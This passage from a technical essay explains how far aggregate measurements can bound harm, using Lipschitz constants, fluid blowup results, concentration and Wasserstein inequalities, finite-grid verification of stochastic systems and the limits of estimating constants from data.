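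That exception about constants is serious for safety work. *Uniform-in-Time and Uniform-in-Temperature Particle Approximations of Coulomb MMD Flows* (2026) states the Landau–Kolmogorov inequality in several dimensions with an unspecified constant C_d. That is enough to prove that an error goes to zero, but a regulator who must set a limit on M needs the value of C_d. The exponents are easier to find because units alone determine them. In d dimensions, L^(d/(d+1)) × M^(1/(d+1)) is the only product of powers of L and M that has the units of a concentration.

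The limit on steepness, L, also has to hold everywhere, not just on average. In two dimensions, a field can have a spike of any height even when the integral of its squared slope is arbitrarily small, if the spike is narrow enough and tapers logarithmically. Finding gentle slopes at most sampling points in a survey is therefore not enough to establish L.

### With no limit on steepness

Without L, the cone under the peak can be arbitrarily thin, so the total does not limit the peak's height. Diffusion and viscosity smooth out sharp differences, but physics does not always guarantee an L. In 2026, proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of viscous flow, showed that viscosity can fail to provide one.

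OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, released on 8 September 2026, studies a three-dimensional incompressible fluid that starts from rest. A smooth force pushes on the fluid within a bounded region for a limited time. For every positive viscosity, the paper constructs such a force and a flow whose total kinetic energy stays below a fixed level while its highest speed grows without limit as time t approaches 1. In this example, the kinetic energy is the aggregate, and the highest speed anywhere in the fluid corresponds to the harm.

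The fast fluid is in a slender vortex that shrinks towards a point. If τ is the time remaining, the vortex's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2), its speed grows slightly faster than τ^(−1/2), and its kinetic energy falls slightly more slowly than τ^(1/2). Each time τ falls by a factor of 10,000, the speed rises about a hundredfold and the energy falls to about a hundredth. The volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows, so the most dangerous part of the flow contributes less and less to the aggregate.

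Any flow satisfies the equations if you define the force as whatever is left over when you plug the flow in, so the difficulty was to keep the force smooth. The vortex alone would need an infinite force in the ring of fluid around it. OpenAI adds oscillating pulses to that ring. Their transport of momentum cancels the part of the force that would become infinite.

The cone argument still holds at every moment before t = 1. The same sum over spherical shells shows that the peak speed is at most (15L³K/π)^(1/5), where L is the steepness and K is the kinetic energy, half the integral of squared speed. In the core, the steepness grows roughly like 1/τ, fast enough that the bound goes to infinity even though the core's energy goes to zero. The bound grows at nearly the same rate as the peak speed.

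Speed can become infinite even without an outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) reported on 20 November that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had used AI heavily to prove blowup in three dimensions with no force, and that a version of the proof was in the proof checker Lean. They numerically built an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then used rigorous perturbation theory to turn it into an exact one. Tao does not discuss energy in the post, so the claim that energy stays finite rests on OpenAI's theorem for the case with a force.

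Mathematicians already had reason to doubt that energy could control speed. In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, Tao (2014) altered the equation's nonlinear part but kept the energy identity and essentially all the standard upper bounds on that part. Solutions of the altered equation can blow up, so any proof of smoothness that used only those properties would be wrong, because it would also apply to the altered equation.

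A different aggregate, the total of the cubed speed, does better. As OpenAI recounts, Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák proved that an unforced flow stays smooth if this total stays bounded. OpenAI's flow has a force, so their theorem does not apply to it directly, but the scalings in the paper imply that the total in the core grows without limit. It grows very slowly, rising by less than 50% while the speed rises a hundredfold, so an operator monitoring it would need good instruments to notice.

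Even a limit on a flow's speed does not limit how steeply its velocity changes from place to place. *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) sketches a two-dimensional flow with varying density, built from ever smaller layers that each make the next one grow. Its vorticity, the local rate of spin, becomes infinite in finite time, although the speed can stay bounded.

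The proofs show that a safety case can't assume L is finite just because the fluid is viscous, started out smooth and has limited energy. The analyst has to get L from measurement, a design limit or a theorem about the flow in question. The proofs don't imply that an accident will happen in any lake, because real water never moves infinitely fast and OpenAI's flow needs a very particular force.

### The worst-off person in a town

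Neighbours can have different exposures even where nearby places have similar concentrations. One household may drink from a contaminated well while the next drinks mains water. Arguments that bound the worst-off person's exposure therefore do not use distance, and their constants are much worse.

If a town of 100,000 people has a mean exposure to a pollutant of 2 micrograms a day, its residents together take in 200,000 micrograms a day, and one person could in principle take in all of it. The upper limit on the worst-off person's exposure is therefore N times the mean, where N is the number of people, just as the limit for n unventilated rooms was n times the average.

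The constant grows with the population. In a town of 200,000 with the same mean, the worst-off person could take in twice as much as in a town of 100,000. If toxicologists decide that no one should exceed 50 micrograms a day, this bound requires a mean of at most 0.0005 micrograms a day in the smaller town and 0.00025 in the larger. N could be replaced by a cap on the ratio of the worst exposure to the mean, if that cap can be justified. Reactor engineers use a similar ratio for power, called the peaking factor.

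Knowing the standard deviation of exposure across the town, σ, also tightens the bound. If one person is d above the mean, the other N − 1 people must together be d below it, so their squared deviations add up to at least d²/(N − 1). Adding the first person's d² gives at least d²N/(N − 1). The total squared deviation is Nσ², so d ≤ σ√(N − 1). With σ = 1, the worst-off person's exposure is at most 2 + 316 = 318 micrograms, instead of 200,000. With σ = 0.1, it is at most 34, and the town meets the toxicologists' limit. The bound still grows with the population, but only as its square root.

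### How many people are above a threshold

If a share p of the town takes in at least T micrograms a day, those people alone contribute at least pT to the mean. So pT cannot exceed the mean, and

share of people at or above T ≤ mean / T.

This is Markov's inequality. For T = 50, at most 4 per cent of the town, or 4,000 people, can reach the threshold. The limit on the share does not depend on the town's size, but the number of people it allows grows with the town. At T = 200,000, the limit is one person in 100,000, which matches the earlier bound on the worst-off person.

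Markov's inequality is also exact. If 4,000 people take in 50 micrograms a day and the other 96,000 take in nothing, the mean is 2 micrograms. We call this the uneven town. In the even town, everyone takes in exactly 2 micrograms a day.

Knowing that the standard deviation σ is 1 rules out the uneven town, where σ is about 9.8. Cantelli's inequality limits the share of people at or above T to σ²/(σ² + (T − mean)²). With T = 50, that is at most 43 people.

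Markov's inequality also applies to places. If half the total squared speed in a flow is K, the volume of fluid moving at speed V or faster is at most 2K/V². OpenAI's vortex stays within this limit throughout, since the volume it occupies shrinks to zero.

### Average harm and the spread of exposure

A mean controls average harm better than it controls the worst case. Let h(e) be one person's chance of falling ill in a year at exposure e, let m be the mean exposure, and suppose the second derivative of h, its curvature, never exceeds K. Expanding h around the mean gives

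h(e) ≤ h(m) + h′(m)(e − m) + ½K(e − m)².

When we average over the town, the deviations from the mean cancel, so the middle term disappears, and the average of (e − m)² is the variance, σ². Average harm is therefore at most h(m) + ½Kσ². The Jensen gap, which is the difference between average harm and the harm at the average exposure, is at most half the curvature times the variance.

Suppose the chance of illness is e²/10,000, at least up to 50 micrograms. In the even town each person's chance is 0.0004, and 40 people fall ill in a year. In the uneven town each of the 4,000 exposed people has a chance of 0.25, and 1,000 fall ill. The curvature is 0.0002 and the variance of exposure in the uneven town is 96, so the bound on the gap is 0.0096 per person, or 960 cases. This equals the actual difference between the towns because h has constant curvature.

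If harm is proportional to exposure, a common assumption in radiation protection at low doses, the curvature is zero and the mean determines the average harm. If harm levels off at high exposures, the curvature there is negative, and spreading the same total exposure unevenly makes the average harm smaller. An upper bound on average harm therefore requires only an upper limit on the curvature.

The variance in the formula must be the variance between people, which people seldom measure. Suppose the town has 50 districts of 2,000 residents, and a health office records only the district means. If each district contains 80 of the 4,000 exposed people, every district mean is 2, so the variance between districts is zero. An office that put zero into the formula would predict 40 cases when there would actually be 1,000.

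### The distance between two distributions

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions of exposure is the smallest average change in exposure per person that turns one into the other. It depends on the whole distributions, not just their means or variances. If the residents of two equally sized towns are ranked by exposure within each town, the distance is the average absolute difference in exposure between residents of the same rank.

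Suppose individual harm has a Lipschitz constant L in exposure (now harm per microgram, not a slope along a river). The harms of two paired residents then differ by at most L times the difference in their exposures. Averaging over the pairs gives

change in average harm ≤ L × W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality adds that W is the largest change in the average that any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can show between the two distributions. So no smaller distance would work for every harm function at once.

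Exposure is such a function, so the two means can differ by at most W. But W can be large even when the means are equal. Turning the even town into the uneven one requires lowering 96,000 people from 2 to 0 and raising 4,000 from 2 to 50. The mean stays at 2, but the average change is (96,000 × 2 + 4,000 × 48)/100,000 = 3.84 micrograms. This is close to the largest possible distance, since no town with a mean of 2 can be more than 4 from the even town.

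For the quadratic risk, the steepest slope up to 50 micrograms is 0.01 per microgram, so the increase is at most 0.01 × 3.84 per person, or 3,840 cases. The true increase is 960. The bound is too high partly because it counts the people whose exposure fell. When the means are equal, upward and downward changes each make up half of W, and only the upward half can raise a harm that never decreases with exposure, so the bound drops to 1,920. The increase would reach the full 3,840 for a substance that harms people equally through excess and deficiency, as a nutrient might, with a risk of 0.01 for each microgram away from 2.

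A threshold harm, such as "anyone at 50 or above falls ill", has no Lipschitz constant, but an analyst can replace the step with a ramp. *Chaos for rescaled measures on Kac's sphere* (2022) lists the price: if the area between the step and a ramp centred on it is ε, the ramp's Lipschitz constant is 1/(4ε), so halving the error doubles the constant. For a safety bound, the ramp should lie on or above the step. Let it rise from 0 at exposure 50 − w to 1 at exposure 50, with slope 1/w. Then

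new share at or above 50 ≤ old share above 50 − w, plus W/w.

If we start from the even town and set w = 48, the old share is zero and the new share is at most 3.84/48, or 8 per cent. Counting only the upward changes halves this bound to 4 per cent, which is exactly the share in the uneven town. Markov's inequality is the special case where everyone starts at zero exposure. W is then the mean, and the ramp with w = T gives the bound mean/T.

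A small Wasserstein distance only weakly limits the harm to the worst-off person. Raising one resident's exposure in the even town from 2 micrograms to 50 moves the distribution by only 48/100,000, or 0.00048. Turning a limit on W into a limit on that person's increase requires multiplying by N again. A distance based on the largest change in the pairing, instead of the average change, would not need this factor, but the health office would have to know the exposure of the most exposed resident to verify it.

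## Carrying the bound through time and a finite model

The bounds so far compare microstates at a single moment. But an operator who reads the aggregates today may have to guarantee safety next week or for thirty years. Two microstates that share a cell today can diverge, so a detail too small to matter now may determine how much harm occurs later.

### How hidden differences grow

Let the microstate x change at the rate f(x), and let K be the Lipschitz constant of f, so that the rates at two microstates differ by at most K times the distance between them. If d(t) is that distance at time t, it cannot grow faster than the two rates differ, which means

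d′(t) ≤ K · d(t).

The product e^(−Kt) · d(t) has the derivative e^(−Kt) · (d′(t) − K · d(t)), which is never positive. The product therefore never rises above its starting value, d(0), and

d(t) ≤ e^(Kt) · d(0).

This is Grönwall's inequality. With K = 1 per day, the factor over ten days is e^10, about 22,000. To guarantee the same accuracy ten days ahead as today, an operator would have to know the initial microstate 22,000 times more precisely, and each further day multiplies that requirement by about 2.7.

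The true growth can be much smaller, because K measures how strongly the rates respond to a difference but not whether the response widens or narrows it. For example, x′ = x and x′ = −x both have K = 1, but over ten days the first multiplies the distance between two solutions by about 22,000 and the second divides it by the same factor. Dynamics that shrink distances this way are called contracting. If an analyst can prove that d′(t) ≤ −c · d(t) for some positive c, the same derivation gives d(t) ≤ e^(−ct) · d(0).

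Contraction can also justify an admissible class. In the two-room example, the ventilation kept the levels within 8 units of each other. Suppose a leak raises the difference s by r units per hour, and fans reduce it by c times its current size per hour. Then s′ ≤ r − cs, so the difference falls whenever it exceeds r/c, and stays below r/c if it starts there. A leak of 8 units per hour with c = 1 per hour gives the limit of 8. Fans twice as strong would halve that limit. If the fans stop, the difference can rise by 8 units every hour.

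### Harm that adds up over a long run

Many safety specifications concern total harm over a long period. Discounting is a common way to keep the total finite. It multiplies the harm at step t by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, harm a hundred steps ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as the same harm now.

The long-run constant comes from two others. L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the harm in a single step. L_P describes the dynamics: starting from two microstates a distance d apart, one random step leads to two distributions whose Wasserstein distance is at most L_P · d. After t steps the distance is at most L_P^t · d, so the expected harms at that step differ by at most L_r · L_P^t · d. Adding up all steps with their discounts gives

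L_r · d · (1 + γL_P + (γL_P)² + …) = L_r / (1 − γL_P) · d.

If γL_P is below 1, the long-run harm therefore has the Lipschitz constant L_r/(1 − γL_P). Otherwise, the series diverges.

| L_P, growth of distance per step | Constant for discounted harm when γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 L_r |
| 1 | 100 L_r |
| 1.01 | 10,000 L_r |
| 1.02 | no finite constant |

Near the threshold, a small error in L_P causes a large error in the constant. For example, measuring L_P as 1.00 when it is 1.01 understates the constant a hundredfold.

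At L_P = 1.02, distances grow by 2 per cent a step while the discount removes only 1 per cent, so later steps contribute more than earlier ones. A weaker bound still holds if harm in each step lies between 0 and 1, because the harms at any step can then differ by at most 1, however far the microstates have diverged. Using the growing limit until it reaches 1, and the limit of 1 from then on, bounds the difference in discounted harm by about 200 · (L_r · d)^0.51, where the exponent is ln(1/γ)/ln(L_P). Long-run harm therefore has a Hölder modulus close to a square root, and halving the bound requires dividing d by about four. The discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is useful only when L_r · d is below about a quarter.

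L_P has to describe the physical system together with its controller. A controller that opens a valve at a reading of 20.0 and shuts it at 20.1 can drive two nearly identical states far apart, even if the physical system alone is contracting.

### Errors in the model

A verifier also has to allow for a world model that is slightly wrong at every step. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved how such errors accumulate. They considered a learned model whose one-step prediction is within a Wasserstein distance Δ of the truth for every state and action. Over one further step, the dynamics multiply the existing error by at most K, now a growth factor per step, and the model adds at most Δ. The error after n steps is therefore at most

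Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

K is the smaller of two constants, the model's and the real system's, so only one of them needs to be small. For K = 0.9, the error never exceeds 10Δ. After 100 steps, it is at most 100Δ for K = 1 and about 312Δ for K = 1.02. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid with obstacles, K = 2 because the distance between two neighbouring robots doubles if one moves away while an obstacle blocks the other. The error after ten steps can then be as large as 1,023Δ.

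They chose the Wasserstein distance because other common measures ignore how far apart two predictions are. If the real system randomly adds or subtracts 1.00 and the model adds or subtracts 1.01, the Wasserstein distance between their predictions is only 0.01. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite whenever the two numbers differ. Total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event, can be 1, its maximum.

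For discounted totals, Asadi and colleagues bound the error by γL_rΔ/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)), again with γK below 1. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, this is 9,900 · L_r · Δ, and a multiplier that large can make a bound on lost value meaningless. The bound cannot be tightened in general, because a deterministic linear model with a linear reward attains it. The proof covers a system with only one available action, so it does not by itself cover a controller that reacts to what it observes.

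### From a continuous process to a grid

A computer can work out the exact probability that a finite Markov chain stays safe. (A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one.) Concentrations and temperatures vary continuously, so a verifier first has to replace the continuous process with a finite chain. Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, survey ways of doing this. For a process without a controller, the basic method has four steps:

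1. Choose a bounded region and partition it into small boxes. Treat everything outside the region as one unsafe state that the process never leaves.
2. Pick a representative point in each box, such as its centre.
3. For every pair of boxes, compute the probability that the process, starting at the representative point of one, is in the other after one step.
4. Work backwards from the end of the period. A box's probability of staying safe is the average of the probabilities for the boxes it can lead to, weighted by the chance of reaching each.

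Each box is a cell in the sense used so far, with the box's position in the grid as the aggregate. The method treats every microstate in a cell as if it were the representative point, and the resulting error in the probability of safety is at most

T · δ · ℓ · V.

T is the number of steps, δ is the largest distance between two points in the same cell, and V is the volume of the region. The kernel Lipschitz constant ℓ bounds how much the next state's probability density can change per unit change in the current state.

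Moving the current state to the representative point shifts it by at most δ, which changes the density of the next state by at most ℓδ at any point. Over the whole region, this moves at most ℓδV of probability. Each of the T steps can add up to this amount, which gives the formula.

To keep the error below ε, the verifier needs δ ≤ ε/(T · ℓ · V). For a unit cube in three dimensions, with a horizon of 100 steps, ℓ = 10 and an allowed error of 0.01, the cells can be at most 0.01/(100 × 10 × 1) = 0.00001 wide. Each edge then has 100,000 intervals, and the grid has 10^15 cells. Storing one eight-byte number per cell would take 8 petabytes, and the full table of transition probabilities has 10^30 entries. With the same settings, the grid would have 100,000 cells in one dimension and 10^30 in six. In three dimensions, halving the allowed error multiplies the number of cells by eight.

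The constants ℓ and L_P measure different things. When the noise is very small, the density of the next state is a tall, narrow spike, so a slight shift changes the density greatly. Lavaei and colleagues point out that the grid error bound grows to infinity as the noise shrinks to zero. Nearly deterministic systems therefore get the worst grid bounds, even though they are often the easiest to predict.

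The survey's running example is a heated room whose temperature should stay between 19 and 21 degrees for 100 steps. A grid divides this range into 400 cells, each 0.005 degrees wide. For Gaussian noise, adding up the change in density over all possible next temperatures gives a single number to use in place of ℓ · V, which the survey puts at 0.39 per degree. The error is then at most about 0.19, so a computed safety probability of 0.95 would guarantee only about 0.76. Using twenty times as many cells would reduce the error to 0.01, which is easy in one dimension. For a comparison between the best controller for the real room and the best for the grid, the error bound is above 8, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

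The room's temperature dynamics are also contracting, which means that two temperatures exposed to the same noise move closer together. A method that uses this property shows that, with probability at least 0.98, the room and its finite model stay within half a degree of each other for all 100 steps. The verifier can then check whether the finite model stays between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees. This guarantee doesn't weaken as the noise shrinks, but it requires a proof of contraction.

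The factor V also means that the region has to be bounded, although Gaussian noise can in principle carry a process any distance. Soudjani and Abate (2015), in *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process*, calculate the error from ignoring everything outside the region. In their example, each step multiplies the state by a, adds a constant and adds Gaussian noise, and the analyst ignores any noise beyond α standard deviations. If a = 0.5, each step squeezes the same probability into half the length, so earlier errors in the density double. Over 100 steps, they grow by a factor of about 10^30. But the tails of the Gaussian fall so quickly that, for noise with a standard deviation of 1, ignoring only noise beyond 13 standard deviations keeps the error near 10^(−7). The region then needs to be only about 52 units wide.

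### Fewer cells and tighter errors

A uniform grid applies the largest value of ℓ everywhere. Adaptive gridding instead makes cells small where the transition probabilities change quickly and large where they change slowly. If ℓ is 10 in one per cent of the cube and 1 in the rest, the steep part needs 10^13 cells and the remainder about 10^12, so the total is about 10^13 instead of 10^15. When the density has well-behaved higher derivatives, refined methods can reduce the number of cells further because their errors shrink with a higher power of δ. If the error in the cube fell with δ² and the other factors stayed the same size, about 30 million cells would be enough.

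Interval Markov models include the error in the finite chain. For each pair of cells, the analyst computes the lowest and highest transition probability over all points in the starting cell, not just at a representative point. The verifier then works backwards twice, once with the most harmful probabilities in the intervals and once with the least harmful. For example, if the chance of an accident is between 0.001 and 0.003 per step in every cell that the process can visit, the risk over 100 steps is between 9.5 and 26 per cent. A safety case needs only the higher figure, because it is an upper envelope.

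Finding the intervals requires solving a minimisation and a maximisation for every pair of cells, although the structure of some systems makes this easy. In return, the result needs no separate error term that grows with the horizon, and Lavaei and colleagues describe these models as better suited to guarantees without a time limit.

Worst cases can still compound, as a quadcopter simulation shows. In *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures*, Schmid, Choi and colleagues (2026) calculated the probability that the aircraft would reach a target within 100 seconds without hitting an obstacle. Its state has twelve dimensions, so a grid with only ten intervals in each would have 10^12 cells. But the noise affects only the horizontal position, and the controller returns the other ten quantities, such as height, speed and tilt, to fixed values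 every 2.5 seconds. A two-dimensional grid of 10-centimetre squares was therefore enough.

This design also avoids the Grönwall factor in the paper's general formula for how far two states in one cell can separate. That factor would be at least e^2.5, or about 12, in each 2.5-second step. The quadcopter's motion doesn't depend on its position, and the controller sends the same inputs for every position in a cell, so two copies of the aircraft that start 5 centimetres apart and meet the same noise stay 5 centimetres apart.

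To get a guarantee, Schmid and colleagues shrank the safe area and assumed at every step that the aircraft would end up in the worst of the neighbouring squares. The table compares the computed probabilities with the success rate in 100 simulated flights.

| Course | Computed lower bound | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.995 | 0.91 |
| "ETH+MIT" | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Zigzag | 0.003 | 0.44 |
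| Labyrinth | 0.003 | 0.40 |
| Balls | 0.000002 | 0.10 |

On the zigzag course, the aircraft succeeded in 44 per cent of flights, while the guaranteed minimum was 0.3 per cent. The difference is largest where the route passes through long, narrow gaps, because the assumed shift to a worse square repeats at every step. Smaller squares would reduce the difference.

The first two rows are more worrying because the supposed lower bound is higher than the observed success rate. The theorem assumes exact transition probabilities, but the researchers estimated them from 200 simulated trajectories for each command, and they attribute the discrepancy to sampling error. The small number of test flights can't explain the first row. If the true success rate were 0.995, the probability of nine or more failures in 100 flights would be a few in a billion.

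The estimated transition probabilities are the more likely cause. A command that fails on average once in 200 tries has a 37 per cent chance of showing no failure in 200 trajectories, yet forty such steps in a row have an 18 per cent chance of including at least one failure. The optimiser also chooses among 100 commands, which favours those whose samples happened to look safe.

Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, give an error bound for grids built entirely from data. One of its two terms is T · δ · ℓ · V again, with an estimated upper limit in place of the true ℓ. In a one-dimensional test where the true constant was 0.0968, their method gave a range of 0.022 to 0.175 from 10,000 samples and 0.057 to 0.142 from 100,000. An engineer who used 0.142 would make the cells about a third smaller than the true constant requires.

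The other term is T times the number of cells times the error in the estimated transition probabilities. A finer grid shrinks the first term but increases this one. For the cube with 10^15 cells, keeping it below 0.01 would require transition probabilities accurate to 10^(−19). The bound is also asymptotic. It drops terms that vanish only as the number of samples goes to infinity, so it can't certify a result from any finite dataset.

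### Merging the states of a finite chain

Lumping shrinks a finite chain that is too large by merging each group of states into one state. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (Michel and Siegle, 2024) bounds the error this causes. Let P be the table of transition probabilities for the original chain, and Π the table for the merged one. Another table, A, spreads each group's probability over its members in fixed proportions. Taking a merged step and then spreading gives ΠA, and spreading first and then taking an original step gives AP. The test for a sound abstraction also compares two orders of doing the same thing, but this comparison yields a number, the one-step mismatch m, which is the largest total difference between the two results from any group.

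After k steps, the total difference between the true and approximate probabilities of all the original states is at most

initial error + k · m.

In continuous time, m is a rate and the elapsed time replaces k. The bound has no exponential factor because running two distributions through the same transition table never increases the total difference between them, so earlier errors don't grow and each step only adds a new one.

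A plant has equal numbers of two kinds of pump. On any day, a reliable pump fails with probability 0.001 and an unreliable one with probability 0.003, and failed pumps stay failed. An analyst merges both kinds into a single state, "running", with a failure probability of 0.002 and an assumed half-and-half mix. The mix is right at the start, so the initial error is zero. After one day, running reliable pumps should make up 0.4995 of the original total and running unreliable ones 0.4985, but the merged model puts both at 0.4990. The two differences add up to a mismatch of 0.001 per day, so the bound after 100 days is 0.1.

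Michel and Siegle also give a sharper version that weights each group's mismatch by the probability of being in that group. Failed pumps cause no mismatch, so this lowers the bound to 0.091. The actual total difference is 0.086.

The error in the probability of any single event is at most half the total difference, or about 0.045 under the sharper bound. The merged model puts the probability that a pump has failed at 18.1 per cent, and the true figure is 17.7 per cent, an error of only about 0.004. But the model overstates the share of all pumps that are unreliable and still running by 0.039, and understates the share that are reliable and still running by 0.043. If the harm depends on which kind of pump is running, the error can come close to the bound.

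## Finding the constant: derivation, data or assumption

Every bound so far has relied on at least one constant that its formula does not supply, such as the steepness of a concentration along a river or the growth rate of hidden differences. An analyst can derive the constant from equations that govern the system, estimate it from observations, or assume a value and defend it by judgement. A derived constant is as reliable as the equations. Observations alone can give a lower limit on the constant, but not the upper limit that a safety bound needs. An assumed constant supports only a conditional claim, such as "if the constant is at most 5, the harm is at most 40". Many constants in use combine these sources. Radiation risk coefficients, for example, combine records of exposed people with an assumed shape for the dose-response curve at low doses, while climate damage estimates rely more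 on judgement.

### Deriving the constant from equations

The constant of 0.03 for the well-mixed lake was derived from the volume of water a swimmer swallows, so nobody had to measure a dose.

In a less obvious example, from statistics, an unknown quantity θ lies between −m and m, and a measurement of it has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A decision rule turns the measurement into a guess in the same range, and the rule's risk at θ is its average squared error. *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* (2026) shows that the risk of any such rule changes by at most 3m² + 4m per unit change in θ.

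A short calculation shows why such a constant must exist. Moving θ changes the error of every guess, and since no error exceeds 2m, this contributes at most 4m to the slope of the risk. Moving θ also shifts the measurements, which makes some guesses more likely and others less. Shifting a Gaussian moves about 0.4 of its probability per unit, and squared errors lie between 0 and 4m², so this contributes at most 1.6m². The total slope is therefore at most 4m + 1.6m², which is somewhat below the paper's constant, so that constant is a valid bound.

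For m = 1 the constant is 7. If a computer evaluates the risk at 201 values of θ spaced 0.01 apart, every value in between is within 0.005 of one of them, so the risk never exceeds the largest computed value by more than 7 × 0.005 = 0.035. The paper also reports the steepest slope between grid points for one simulated rule, to show how conservative the derived constant is. That slope cannot replace the constant, because it covers only one rule and finitely many points.

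Derived constants are often far too large, because a derivation tends to assume the worst case at every step. In a neural network with known weights, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid constant for the whole network. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the product is 1,024. The true constant may be much smaller, because the differences that one layer stretches most are rarely the ones that the next layer stretches most. However, computing the true constant exactly is NP-hard.

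### Why data cannot cap a slope

Without usable equations, the constant can be estimated by measuring the harm at many values of the aggregate and taking the steepest slope, but this estimate can be too low because the harm may change faster between measurements. Suppose an operator measures the dose at the outfall when the lake's mean concentration is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20, and always finds 1.5 times the mean, so the steepest slope is 1.5. The true dose might still spike between 9 and 10, rising to 100 micrograms above that line at 9.5 and returning to it at 10. All 21 measurements would be the same, but the slope on the way up would be 201.5.

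The same construction works for any finite set of measurements. Let f be a function with Lipschitz constant K that matches the data, and let x* be an unmeasured point at a distance r from the nearest measured point, y. Add to f a cone of height h centred on x*, which falls to zero at distance r:

g(x) = h · max(0, 1 − |x − x*|/r).

The cone is zero at every measured point, so f + g matches the data exactly as well as f does. Between y and x*, f changes by at most Kr while g rises by h, so the Lipschitz constant of f + g is at least h/r − K. Since h can be arbitrarily large, the data are compatible with arbitrarily large constants. More measurements reduce r, which makes a cone of a given height narrower and steeper but does not rule it out.

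Accepting 95 per cent confidence instead of certainty does not help. If 10,000 measurements fall at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that they all miss a spike occupying one millionth of the range. A statistical procedure then returns the same upper limit on the constant as it would if there were no spike. Because the spike can be arbitrarily narrow and steep, a procedure that is right 95 per cent of the time for every function would have to return an infinite limit about 95 per cent of the time, even for a straight line.

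Two exact measurements prove that the Lipschitz constant is at least the slope between them. For noisy data, *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) constructs a lower confidence bound, despite its title, and notes that nobody can estimate an upper one without sampling every possible setting.

Keslin's method tests candidate constants one at a time. For each candidate λ, it finds the function that best fits the measured averages among those with a Lipschitz constant of at most λ, then adds up the misfits in units of standard error. The test rejects λ if this total exceeds the 95th percentile of what noise alone would produce. The bound is the smallest λ that the test does not reject.

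For example, suppose the measured harms at two settings one unit apart are 10 and 16, each with a standard error of 1. A function with constant λ can rise by at most λ between the settings, so its total misfit is at least 6 − λ. Noise alone produces a total misfit above 3.16 only 5 per cent of the time, so the test rejects every λ below 2.84. Any λ of 6 or more fits the data perfectly, so the test sets no upper limit on the constant.

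Keslin sets out to show that the bound converges to the true constant as the number of sampled settings grows, and suggests using the bound as an estimate of the constant. Convergence is compatible with the spike argument, because a spike in any particular function has a fixed width and random settings eventually land on it. But nobody knows how many settings that will take. Keslin also suggests accepting a higher error rate, so that the bound overestimates the constant more often. In the example, an error rate of 50 per cent raises the bound to 4.5. But the bound never exceeds 6 at any error rate, because 6 is the steepest slope between the measured averages, so it cannot allow for a spike between settings.

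### Assumptions that permit an upper limit

Data can give an upper limit on the constant once we make an assumption that rules out spikes between measurements, such as a limit on curvature. Suppose the slope changes by at most C per unit, and two neighbouring measurements a distance s apart have a slope of b between them. If the slope reaches a peak p somewhere in the gap, it cannot fall faster than C per unit on either side, so its average over the gap is at least p − Cs/2. That average is b, so p ≤ b + Cs/2. For the 21 dose measurements, the largest b is 1.5 and s = 1, so a curvature limit of C = 0.2 would prove that the constant is at most 1.6.

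The analyst now has to justify C instead. A smoothed version of the 100-microgram spike that fits inside the same gap needs a curvature of at least 1,600, and the measurements cannot rule that out either. Estimating C from the data would require a limit on how fast the curvature changes, and estimating that limit would require a further one.

Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, estimate the constant from archives of past operation to design controllers for systems with partly unknown dynamics. They compute the slopes between pairs of records, fit a smooth density to those slopes, and take as their estimate the slope at which the density falls below a small threshold. The fitted density spreads beyond the largest observed slope, which raises the estimate. On five test functions of one variable, with at least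 100 samples, every estimate exceeded the true constant. For one function with a true constant of 8.38, the average estimate from 100 samples was 8.97. None of the five functions has a narrow spike that 100 samples would be likely to miss.

Their theorem assumes that the function is twice continuously differentiable, that samples are uniformly distributed, and that the region spanned by the data contains the steepest slope. It then limits the probability that the steepest observed slope falls short of the true constant by more than a small margin. For n samples of d variables, this probability is at most

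3 · exp(−n · κ · δ^(2d−1)),

where δ sets the size of the margin and κ depends on d. The margin also includes a constant that depends on the function's curvature, so anyone who wants to convert the observed slope into an upper limit again needs to know the curvature.

The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of variables, because a pair must be both close to the steepest point and aligned with the steepest direction. For δ = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, and taking κ as 1 for illustration, the theorem requires 41 samples for one variable, about 4,100 for two, 410,000 for three and 4 × 10^11 for six. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) proves lower bounds on the number of samples needed to estimate the constant, and proposes a faster estimator based on least-squares regression.

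Other methods assume that unobserved slopes resemble observed ones. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a method by Wood and colleagues that draws batches of pairs from a dataset and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and uses the distribution's finite upper endpoint as the constant. A spike that affects one pair in a billion would probably not appear in the maxima. Zhang and Soudjani, who need the constant for their grid bound, repeat their estimate on fresh samples and average the steepest slopes. This makes the estimate more stable, but every repetition can miss the same spike.

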